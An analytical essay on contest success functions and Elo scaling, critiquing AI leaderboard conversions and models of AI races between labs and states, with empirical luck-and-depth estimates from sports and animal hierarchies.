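We can compare the curves fairly by scaling each one so that a gap of 1 gives the stronger side a 75% chance of winning. On the logistic curve, this gap is about 191 Elo points. The table shows the weaker side's chance at other gaps. In the last column, each side's performance is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of its ability.

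| Gap | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy | Noise with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 37% | 35% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.9% | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.35% | 7.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.002% | under one in a billion | 3.2% | 0 |

At gaps of up to 1, the columns are almost the same. At a gap of 10, the weaker side's chance ranges from 1 in 31 to zero, depending on the curve. On the logistic curve, each extra unit of gap divides the weaker side's odds by three. On the normal curve, each extra unit divides the odds by a larger factor than the last. On the Cauchy curve, doubling a large gap only halves the weaker side's chance.

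The logistic, normal and Cauchy curves all have asymptotic dominance. None has a luck floor, but the Cauchy curve can appear to have one over any range of gaps we are likely to observe. An estimate that a rival has one chance in 60,000 of winning depends far more on the choice of the logistic curve than on the size of the lead.

Cauchy noise suits contests in which a single rare event can outweigh a large difference in ability. When the gap is large, an upset almost always comes from one extreme performance, either a brilliant one by the weaker side or a disastrous one by the stronger. A chess player who occasionally misses a game would produce upsets of this kind. Normal noise suits contests in which each performance is the sum of many small, independent pieces of luck. When a performance mixes both kinds of luck, the frequency of small upsets may not indicate the frequency of large ones.

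Data could distinguish between the curves if very unequal sides met often enough. In 1,000 games at a gap of 4, we would expect about 12 upsets on the logistic curve, 3 or 4 on the normal curve and 78 on the Cauchy curve. At a gap of 10, we would expect about 32 on the Cauchy curve and almost certainly none on the other two. A long record without upsets could therefore rule out a Cauchy curve, but we could not use it to determine whether the true chance was one in 60,000 or one in a billion.

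Published ratings often extrapolate far beyond the results that support them. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 language models set programming puzzles for one another. A model scored a point if it could solve its own puzzle and its opponent could not. GPT-5.4 had the highest rating, 1746, and GPT-4o the lowest, 135. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives GPT-4o about one chance in 10,700 of winning a duel against GPT-5.4, but each pair of models met only six times. Results against models of intermediate strength help to place the two on one scale, but the estimate still depends on the logistic curve being right far out in its tail.

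### What results can identify

Changing the scale on which ability is measured can make some statements about ability false, but the competitors stay in the same order as long as the new score rises with the old one. For example, if we replace every score with its cube, the ranking from best to worst doesn't change.

Equal gaps also have a clear meaning, as long as the chance of winning depends only on the gap. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, whatever the shape of the link function. The shape does affect how often we predict A will beat C, which is 90% of the time on the logistic curve, 91% on the normal curve and 85% on the Cauchy curve. Games between A and C can therefore test the choice of curve, but we would need about 2,700 of them before the difference between the logistic and normal predictions reached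 two standard errors, even if we knew the other two percentages exactly.

"Twice as capable" has no fixed meaning in these models. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so ratios of Elo ratings are meaningless. A player with a 400-point Elo lead has ten times the opponent's Bradley-Terry strength, but that ratio depends on a convention. If we square every strength and change the exponent m from 1 to 1/2, the predictions stay the same, but the player is now a hundred times as strong.

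Several AI benchmarks from 2026 state these limits. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the Elo scale as one "on which only differences are meaningful". *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for AI systems that act as judges, fits Bradley-Terry strengths and converts them to Elo points. Multiplying all strengths by the same number doesn't change the fit, so the researchers first rescale them to an average of 1. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which compares objects designed by AI models, fixes the average rating at 1000. A rating of 1200 therefore means 200 points above the average of that field, and the same object would rate lower in a stronger field.

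Ratings are also hard to compare across different sets of contestants. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate ratings for each judge and each set of contestants, fixing one contestant at zero each time. The researchers warn that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted". If one system has 1300 points on one leaderboard and another has 1200 on a second, we don't know which is better, let alone by how much.

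The unit of the scale can also go wrong. In 2026 two papers gave different probabilities for the same gap of 400 points. Henniger and Poesia read it as a 91% chance of winning. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, read it as 73% in their conversion table. The difference comes from the base of the power:

- 1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 1/1.1, or 91%;
- 1 / (1 + e^(−400/400)) = 1/1.37, or 73%.

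A rating scale can use base 10 or base e, but only base 10 gives Elo points. Software that fits the Bradley-Terry model usually works with natural logarithms of the strengths. To convert these to Elo points, we multiply them by 400/ln 10 (about 174), as *ArtifactArena* and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* do. Moondra and colleagues multiply by 400 instead, so 400 points on their scale are worth only 174 Elo points. This is inconsistent with their main text, which equates a 400-point gap with odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning.

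The mistake affects one of the paper's main illustrations. Moondra and colleagues studied about 89,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They report that only 50 points separated the top-ranked model from the fiftieth, and conclude that the top model would win 53% of votes between the two. If the site's ratings are ordinary Elo points, the figure is 57%. That makes the edge over an even chance seven percentage points instead of three, though the contest is still close. The paper's argument that voters in different languages prefer different models doesn't depend on this conversion.

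Confusing the two bases causes a larger error when the gap is larger. In the puzzle duels, GPT-5.4 finished 301 points ahead of the next model, GPT-5.5. That gap gives it an 85% chance of winning a duel in base 10, but a 68% chance in base e. A leaderboard gap therefore can't be converted into a win probability without knowing the formula that produced it.

### Whether progress in Elo points is linear or exponential

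The choice of scale has also caused a dispute about the pace of AI progress. The computer scientist Ed Felten observed that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for decades, while computers became exponentially faster. He took this as evidence that exponential growth in the inputs to AI may produce slower growth in its performance. Some readers objected that a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in quality.

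Felten replied in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post for Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), and accepted the mathematics behind the objection. Raising a fixed number to the power of each Elo rating gives a scale he calls "ExpElo", on which the ratio of two players' ratings predicts the result. Both scales give the same predictions, but a straight line on the Elo scale is an exponential curve on the ExpElo scale. He gave the historical growth rate as about 50 Elo points a year. At that rate, Bradley-Terry strength grows by a third every year and doubles about every two and a half years.

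Felten nevertheless considered Elo ratings the natural measure of chess skill. He pointed out that Arpad Elo proposed the scale, and chess officials adopted it, long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and that the American chess federation's 200-point classes are evenly spaced on it. He asked why we should switch scales when the players are machines.

This argument shows that Elo points are a convenient way to sort players, but not that they measure how much intelligence a player has. Elo fitted his scale to those classes, so the even spacing reflects his decision as well as the nature of chess. A commenter, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that we have only an ordering of players from worse to better. He wrote that any number we attach to the order is arbitrary, so we cannot infer a general trend from how fast that number grows. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for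 chess, but said that many other tasks have an obvious natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong.

An error rate has a meaning outside the contest, since we can count the mistakes and work out their consequences. But we still have to choose between a linear and an exponential description of progress. If errors fall from 8% to 4% and then to 2%, we can say that progress has slowed, from four percentage points to two, or that errors have halved each time. A second commenter pointed out that such measures are bounded, and that the hard cases remain at the end.

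Liedes's objection needs qualifying, because win rates carry more information than a bare ordering as long as the same link function fits many pairs of players. With a gain of 50 Elo points a year, each year's program scores 57% against the previous year's and, if the Elo formula holds, 91% against the program from eight years earlier. Both sides can agree on these figures, but they disagree about whether to call the trend linear or exponential, which no chess result could decide.

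Felten's post contains another argument that doesn't depend on the scale, because no player can do better than perfect play. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves. By Felten's rough reckoning, it plays perfectly in half of its games. It would score evenly against a perfect opponent in those games, so even if it lost all the others, it would score 25% overall. That puts it no more than 200 Elo points below perfection. Felten cited an estimate by Ken Regan, who studies computer chess, that perfect play would rate about 3600. That estimate could be wrong, but the limit would still exist. The best program on Felten's graph was then at about 3400, and he put AlphaZero, a newer program from Google's DeepMind, at perhaps 3500. He expected progress to level off within a few years.

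### A cap on the advantage from intelligence

Luuk's model of scientific discovery shows how a result of choosing a particular scale can look like a law. The model's intelligence score, β, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means always picking the best available hypothesis. Luuk proves that the ratio of two agents' discovery rates can never exceed the ratio of their scores. He presents this limit as a property of the agents that holds however difficult the environment is. He ran simulations with several levels of intelligence and compared an agent at 0.9 with three weaker ones.

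| Weaker agent's score | Ceiling on the speed-up | Largest speed-up in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 0.009 | 100 | 55.4 |
| 0.0009 | 1,000 | 82.4 |

The simulations always stay below the ceiling, but they don't test whether it exists in reality, because the simulated agents follow the rule Luuk used to derive it. The ceilings follow from the scores he chose. Since no score can exceed 1, the largest possible ratio is 1 divided by the weaker agent's score. A stronger agent can outpace an ordinary scientist with a score of 0.1 by a factor of at most 10. If the same scientist had a score of 0.01, the ceiling would be 100.

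The tight match between the ceiling on the speed-up and the ratio of scores comes from the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose we measure intelligence by the odds β/(1 − β) instead. The scores 0.1 and 0.9 become 1/9 and 9, so the abler agent is now 81 times as intelligent, and a perfect agent has an infinite score. The agents behave exactly as before, so when one hypothesis in ten is productive, the abler one is still 4.8 times as fast. The speed-up still can't exceed the ratio of intelligence levels, but that limit has risen from 9 to 81, which is too high to be useful.

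The stronger agent's advantage is limited on any scale because the model assumes that every test takes the same time whoever runs it. An agent can be faster only by wasting less time on failed tests, and the best it can do is succeed on every test. A perfect agent's advantage is therefore 1 divided by the weaker agent's success rate. If the weaker agent succeeds on 19% of its tests, no rival can be more than about 5.3 times as fast at finding the next productive hypothesis. If it succeeds on 1%, the limit is 100 times.

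In the simulations, the size of the problem also limits the speed-up. In the scenario with fast digital experiments and no safeguards, an agent starts with at most 990 untested hypotheses, 900 of them useless by design. The agent at 0.9 finished after 10.5 tests on average. Trying every hypothesis once would take at most 990 tests, so the speed-up could not exceed about 94, far below the theoretical ceiling of 1,000. The weakest agent took 814 tests, which makes the actual speed-up 77.

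The assumption of equal test times affects the answer much more. If a more intelligent agent could also run its tests in half the time, the speed-up in the example would double from 4.8 to 9.6, exceeding the supposed ceiling of 9. If it could run them in a tenth of the time, the speed-up would be 48. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". He argues that better methods need slow testing before anyone can rely on them, but he accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, a possibility the simulations leave out. His results on safeguards depend on a similar assumption, that compulsory authorization delays last equally long for both agents and neither can get round them. When he added these delays to the digital scenario, the advantage of the agent at 0.9 over the one at 0.1 fell from 8.6 to 2.8.

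Even a firm cap on speed would not guarantee the weaker agent a fair chance of winning. Suppose one agent makes discoveries nine times as fast as another, and both make them at random moments. The slower agent wins one time in ten if the first discovery decides the contest, but only about four times in a million if the winner is the first to make ten discoveries.

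## Contestants who choose how hard to compete, and models of an AI race

Predicting a chess game from ratings assumes that both players make their usual effort. In lobbying, war and commercial research, contestants decide how much to spend by weighing a better chance of winning against the cost. A strong favourite may save effort because it expects to win anyway. A weaker rival may give up, or gamble on a dangerous shortcut. The link function still turns strengths into a probability, but the strengths now depend on the prize, the costs and what each side expects the other to do. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no contestant could gain by changing only its own choice.

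### Effort between two unequal contestants

Sometimes the choice of effort leaves the odds unchanged. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022), in *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, showed that two players with different skills generally have an equilibrium in which both try equally hard. Extra effort changes the result only when the two performances would otherwise be almost level, and the chance of that is the same for both players, so they have the same incentive to try harder. If effort adds to ability, the equal efforts cancel out and the odds can be calculated from the gap in skill alone.

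Both players may still try less hard than they would against an equal. On the logistic curve, the benefit of a little extra effort is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. This product is 0.25 in an even contest and 0.08 at a gap of 400 Elo points. Bastani and colleagues found that in other versions of the contest, a more unequal pairing can increase effort.

The odds do change when the stronger side's advantage is a lower cost of effort. Suppose the contest follows the ratio form and A's cost per unit of effort is half of B's. With the exponent m at 1, A makes twice B's effort and wins 67% of the time. For every m above 2, A wins just 75% of the time, because the contestants adjust their efforts to the steeper curve. If the efforts stayed at 2 and 1, raising m would push A's chance towards certainty. The 75% figure follows from a result Ewerhart proved in 2017,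 that when costs are proportional to effort and the contest is decisive enough, the chances are the same as if the greater effort won for certain. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2021) builds on this result.

Although the greater effort always wins, A, the abler contestant, wins only 75% of the time because both sides have to randomise their effort. If one side's effort were predictable, the rival could win by going slightly higher. B makes no effort in half of the contests. In the other half, B's effort is as likely as A's to be the higher one, so B wins a quarter of all contests. If A's costs were a tenth of B's, A would win 95% of the time.

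Levine and Mattozzi also consider contests in which the contestant who makes less effort wins by luck with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, A's chance of winning falls only slightly, from 75% to 72.5%.

### When lower costs bring greater success

Levine and Mattozzi wanted results that don't depend on a particular contest success function. They measure success by a contestant's chance of winning minus its cost of effort, with the cost expressed as a fraction of the prize. They set aside "peaceful" equilibria, in which neither side makes an effort and each has an even chance. These arise when effort is too expensive for the little it adds to the chance of winning, and a cost advantage is then worth nothing. For all other equilibria they prove three main results:

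- If each additional unit of effort costs one contestant less, its rival cannot have the greater success by pre-empting it, which means committing to consistently higher effort to discourage it.
- A contestant with a large enough cost advantage always has the greater success. It is enough, for example, that the contestant could keep more than half the prize, after costs, against the highest effort its rival would ever make.
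- A contestant whose costs are lower by the same proportion at every level of effort always has the greater success. It also wins at least half the time.

The conditions matter because having lower total costs at every level of effort isn't enough to make a contestant the likely winner. In one of their examples, equal efforts give even chances and a lead of one unit guarantees victory. A's first unit of effort is free, and each further unit costs 4/7 of the value of the prize. B's first two units cost 3/7 each, and each further unit costs 4/7. A therefore has the lower total cost at every level, with two units costing A 4/7 and B 6/7. Yet in one equilibrium A stops at its free unit, B makes two units of effort, and B wins for certain. B wins because its second unit costs less than A's. Matching B would cost A 4/7 of the prize for an even chance, which is worth only half of it.

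These results do not depend on the exact contest success function. Levine and Mattozzi prove that if one contestant has strictly greater success in every equilibrium, that contestant also does under any function close enough to the original. A large change in decisiveness can still turn a contested equilibrium into a peaceful one.

With three or more players, the prizes also affect who tries hardest. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player Strength and Effort in Contests*, point out that when economists represent strength by making effort easier or the prize more valuable for the stronger player, that player always tries harder. In their model, a player's output is instead its effort plus a random level of skill, and stronger players tend to draw higher levels. Stronger players try harder if only the best performer wins a prize, but weaker players try harder if everyone except the worst performer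 gets the same prize. This is because extra effort makes a difference near the cut-off for a prize, and strong players are more often close to first place, while weak players are more often close to last. When there are several identical prizes, players of middling strength may try hardest. The same difference in skill can therefore produce a wider or narrower difference in performance, depending on how the prizes are awarded.

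All of these results are theorems. Applying them to a real rivalry would require evidence about the contestants' costs, which a record of wins and losses does not contain.

### A race that the highest score always wins

In most models of an AI race, the contestants choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams.

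If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so its win has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1. The second team would do so because a nearly 10% chance of building a successful AI is better for it than losing, which gets it nothing.

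Armstrong and colleagues compare three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams with e at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners, and the race is safer in every column. Ignorance is always the safest condition. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even two very capable teams take large risks if they are close together. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity, however, and public information can be safer when both e and μ are low. Adding teams increases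 the danger except in some cases with private information.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) also keeps the rule that the highest score is certain to win, and adds a promise by every firm to donate part of its profits to good causes if it wins. The promise makes losing less bad compared with winning, so it has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize and consider a donation half as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls in effect from 1 to 2/3, and a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.4. Bova and colleagues suggest that their main conclusions may hold in a wide range of similar models, but they took the assumption of a certain win from earlier work, and it has no data behind it.

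### What chance does to the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the certain win with a probability that rises along a logistic curve as a competitor's lead in performance grows. Two states compete, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. With the decisiveness parameter m at 10, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 73% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues.

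A larger role for chance makes the race safer when the states don't know their capabilities, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds of winning by less. With the maximum capability and enmity both at 1, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives a 50% chance of disaster when the better performer is certain to win, 42% at m = 10, 31% at m = 5 and zero at m = 2. Across all their assumptions about information, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, though not for every combination of parameters.

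In the original model with maximum enmity, making every team's capabilities public never makes the race safer than leaving each team to know only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead guarantees victory. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back drastically on safety. The danger from close races outweighs the benefit from unequal ones when decisiveness is high, but when a small lead is worth little, the benefit is larger and public information reduces the risk.

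They also find that, whatever the states know about each other, if the eventual loser's safety choices also affect the chance of disaster, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows relative to the winner's. Each state then bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, so both take too few.

The advice to share or conceal information about capabilities therefore depends on m, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas. On that reasoning, a race to scale up a known method would be more decisive than a race to discover a new one. This helps rank technologies, but it doesn't establish whether m for AI is above or below the level at which the conclusion about openness reverses.

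### Racing or pausing

Whether two countries would race to superintelligence or agree to pause also depends on this unmeasured number. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leader's chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy is

1 / (1 + e^(−D/s))

Here D is the leader's lead in capability and s is technological uncertainty. Decisiveness is 1/s, so s = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10 in the previous model. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 73% of the time at s = 0.1 and 62% at s = 0.2. As s approaches zero, D/s grows without limit, so the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% for any lead.

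Each country either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Racing against a rival that has paused adds 0.15 to a country's capability. A laggard that starts 0.1 behind a pausing leader can therefore end up 0.05 ahead by racing, which gives it a 62% chance of winning at s = 0.1.

The analysis yields four cases. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is that both countries race. In "Trust", it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, so the result depends on what each country expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. Which case applies depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. The table applies the paper's threshold formulas to a lead of 0.1 in a winner-takes-all race.

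| Uncertainty s | Preemption, if a catastrophe costs | Trust, if it costs | Safe Harmony, if it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | less than 5.7 | more than 5.7 | never |
| 0.1 | less than 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | more than 4.3 |
| 0.2 | less than 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 | more than 1.4 |

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race at s = 0.1 and both pause at s = 0.2, even though their capabilities and values are the same in both cases. As s approaches zero, a leader that pauses while its rival races is sure to lose, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% whether the leader pauses or races. The leader then prefers to race if its rival races, however bad a catastrophe would be, so a mutual pause is never the only stable outcome.

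Subversion needs a larger lead, more than about 0.13 at s = 0.1 or 0.12 at s = 0.2. If the lead is 0.3 and s = 0.1, the leader pauses however much harm a catastrophe would do, while the laggard races unless the harm exceeds 3.9. Racing gives the laggard an 18% chance of winning. At s = 0.2 that chance rises to 32%, but the laggard stops racing once the harm exceeds 1.9, because it has less to gain from extra risks when it can win by luck.

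A mutual pause is stable at every value of s if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 5.7 times the value of a safe victory, though a pause may not be the only stable outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites surveys of AI researchers to support the 15% risk, but the two values of s in its charts are illustrative and not based on data.

The interpretation of s is also doubtful. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always wins. Raising s only makes their chances more equal. To represent that uncertainty, the model would need a third outcome in which neither country builds superintelligence. Adding this outcome could affect the decision to pause differently than making the chances more equal does.

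*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, focuses on the laggard's temptation to gamble. Two states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gain a chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one when enmity is high, and safer when enmity is low.

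These conclusions depend on hostility and the laggard's position, but not on decisiveness, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. Decisiveness should still matter, since a laggard gambles only if cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning. A shortcut that leaves the laggard slightly behind is worthless if the better performer always wins, but it could be worth nearly half the prize if the probability of winning follows a logistic curve.

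### A contest sensitivity fitted to an assumed race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns a value to decisiveness in a race between three AI companies. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If they survive, a logistic contest awards a commercial prize, and a lab's odds against a rival depend on how many months earlier it finishes. The contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5, equivalent to a lead of 156 Elo points. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

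Gan derives this value by assuming that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and working out how strong the contest must be to make that choice rational. At this speed the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff, is about 1.39, and one more month of delay would lower it by 0.083. Impatience, together with the fact that each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, accounts for 0.0075 of that reduction. The contest must account for the remaining 0.075, which requires a κ of 0.075 if the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, or 0.15 if it makes up only a quarter. The calculation uses no data on past product launches or market shares.

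| Contest sensitivity κ, per month | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.0375 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 0.075 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would spend 0.06% on capability research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. Racing labs go faster than this at any level of decisiveness, even when κ is zero, because each lab ignores most of the danger it imposes on the others. They would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, since no lab could then get ahead and κ would have no effect.

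The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends heavily on κ, which is unmeasured. With the technology held fixed, lowering κ by a fifth, to 0.061, halves the share that the labs spend on capability research, to 25%. Raising κ by a tenth, to 0.082, increases the share by half, to 75%. The chance of catastrophe changes less over this range, from 66% to 79%, because much of the danger remains even in the slower race.

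Gan concludes that removing the contest would close 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. That figure assumes the contest is removed first. If each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the contest is no longer the larger cause of the gap.

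No value of κ makes spending 50% a rational choice for racing labs if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50% does better either by slowing almost to zero or by racing as fast as it can. The contest still rewards speed in these cases, so the lack of a suitable κ doesn't show that a race would be slow. It does show that we couldn't work out how decisive a contest is from the labs' speed alone. We would also need to know how dangerous and how long the race was.

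## What records of games, sports, animal hierarchies and battles show

When the same kind of contest has been repeated many times, we can estimate the link function from the results instead of assuming one. Games and sports have the largest records, and contests for rank among animals have the most lopsided results. Records of battles are scarcer and harder to interpret, but we can use them to test formulas based on the size of each side's forces.

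### Luck and depth in fifteen records

Jerdee and Newman fitted their luck-floor model to fifteen records of games, human hierarchies and animal hierarchies. The model includes the competitors' scores, luck and depth of competition. Luck is the share of contests that are coin tosses, which is twice the floor. Depth is the number of skill levels between a typical pair of competitors, where one level is the gap at which the better competitor wins 73% of the time (about 174 Elo points).

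They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value is before seeing the results. Their prior made every value of luck equally plausible and put half of the probability on depths below 4. A computer then drew many combinations of luck, depth and scores, favouring those that made the recorded results likely. The estimates in the table are averages over these draws. The last column comes from a separate fit without luck.

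| Record | Competitors | Contests | Depth | Luck | Depth if luck is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 587 | 23,477 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| NBA basketball | 240 | 10,002 | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Online chess | 917 | 7,007 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 1.04 |
| Men's professional tennis | 1,272 | 29,397 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 1.34 |
| Men's international football | 1,976 | 7,208 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 1.58 |
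| Super Smash Bros. Melee (video game) | 125 | 1,951 | 1.77 | 0.07 | 1.55 |
| Friendships at a school | 774 | 2,799 | 3.54 | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| Hiring by computer science departments | 205 | 4,388 | 4.25 | 0.01 | 3.88 |
| Hiring by business departments | 112 | 7,856 | 4.36 | 0.01 | 4.07 |
| Wild vervet monkeys | 41 | 2,930 | 6.01 | 0.07 | 3.57 |
| Domestic dogs | 27 | 1,143 | 8.74 | 0.11 | 3.76 |
| Captive baboons | 53 | 4,464 | 13.19 | 0.02 | 9.37 |
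| Captive sparrows | 26 | 1,238 | 22.92 | 0.02 | 8.68 |
| Captive mice | 30 | 1,230 | 26.48 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Captive hyenas | 29 | 1,913 | 100.58 | 0.02 | 9.83 |

Some of these contests are contests only by analogy. A student wins when another student names them as a friend and they don't name that student in return. A university wins when another university hires one of its doctoral graduates.

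All six games and sports are shallow, the human hierarchies are deeper, and the animal hierarchies are deepest. On these estimates, the better of two typical Scrabble players wins about 65% of games, while the dominant of two typical hyenas wins about 99% of encounters.

The evidence for a luck floor is weak in sport. Estimates of luck run from 0.04 to 0.13, but values close to zero generally fit almost as well. High luck and low depth both make results more even, so a record of fairly balanced games can't separate them. In the deeper hierarchies, very unequal competitors meet often enough to show whether the weaker one sometimes wins. Jerdee and Newman find strong evidence of luck in many of these. Mice have the highest floor, with the weaker animal having about one chance in eight of winning however unequal the pair. For hyenas, baboons and sparrows the floor is only about 1%. The hiring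 records are deep but show almost no luck, because lower-ranked departments rarely place their graduates at higher-ranked ones.

Leaving out luck can distort the rest of the model. When Jerdee and Newman set it to zero for the mice, the estimated depth falls from 26.5 to 2.1, close to the values for sport. Without luck, the curve can fit upsets between very unequal mice only by becoming much flatter everywhere. Both versions give the better of two typical mice a little under a 90% chance of winning, but they differ for other pairs. At a fifth of the typical gap in ability, the stronger mouse wins 87% of the time in the model with luck and 60% in the one without. At twice the typical gap, the figures are 87.5% and 98.5%.

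Jerdee and Newman fitted the models to four-fifths of each record and checked the probabilities they gave to the results in the remaining fifth, repeating this at least 50 times per record. The model with both luck and depth predicted best on every record, within statistical uncertainty, although the version without luck did about as well in most sports. The models differed less in how well they predicted the winner alone, so a luck floor affects how confident we should be in a favourite more than it affects which side to favour.

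Jerdee and Newman suggest that animals would have no reason to compete if the result were never in doubt. That is plausible, but the luck parameter also picks up anything else that fixed scores cannot explain, such as an animal rising in rank during the study or a cycle in who beats whom. The type of contest matters too. In *Social rank-order stability of mice revealed by a novel food competition paradigm*, pairs of mice competed for food and then met head-on in a narrow tube. In every pair, the winner of the last food trial won all four tube trials, with no sign of a one-in-eight minimum chance of an upset. But in *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies*, success in tube contests correlated only moderately with how often a mouse chased others (0.34, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and in some groups not at all. The luck estimate of 0.25 for one colony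 is therefore not a constant for mice.

### Why depth describes a population as well as a game

Depth measures how far apart the competitors are, so it depends on who takes part. Jerdee and Newman point out that a tournament of chess masters would have few levels even though chess as a whole has many. Online chess therefore isn't necessarily a simpler game than international football, although its depth in the table is lower.

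Their chess record covers a random 5% of the players on one website who had played at least 200 games. The best and worst of these players are about 4.2 levels apart, or 730 Elo points. The course notes in University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) count eleven classes of 200 points between an adult beginner and the world champion, a range three times as wide. The same notes put the teams of America's National Football League (NFL) within about two classes of each other. Games between professional teams provide little evidence of how well those teams would do against amateurs.

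Jerdee and Newman conjecture that sports are shallow because players and spectators prefer games whose outcome is uncertain. They confirm that results are generally less predictable in shallow competitions, with the mice as the main exception. This suggests a reason why sports records contain so few very uneven games, but it doesn't establish that a taste for suspense made sports shallow.

The treatment of draws also affects depth. Jerdee and Newman removed draws from the chess and football records, where they made up between 10% and 30% of games. Suppose draws followed the pattern that Szczecinski and Djebbi found in Elo's method. A player 100 points ahead would then win about three games for every loss, so an estimate from decisive games alone would put the lead at 200 points. The real draw rates are lower than that pattern implies, so the distortion is probably smaller. Even so, a depth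 based on decisive games isn't directly comparable with a gap in official ratings.

The choice of prior affects the results somewhat when records are sparse, although Jerdee and Newman report that their qualitative conclusions hold under other priors. The method of summarising the fit matters more. If one takes the single most probable combination of luck, depth and scores instead of averaging over many combinations, the estimated depth of basketball rises from 1.01 to 10.79, and that of the hyenas from 101 to 168. Jerdee and Newman reject these higher figures as biased. Doubling the depth and halving every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, but scores near zero are more probable under the prior, so this method overestimates depth.

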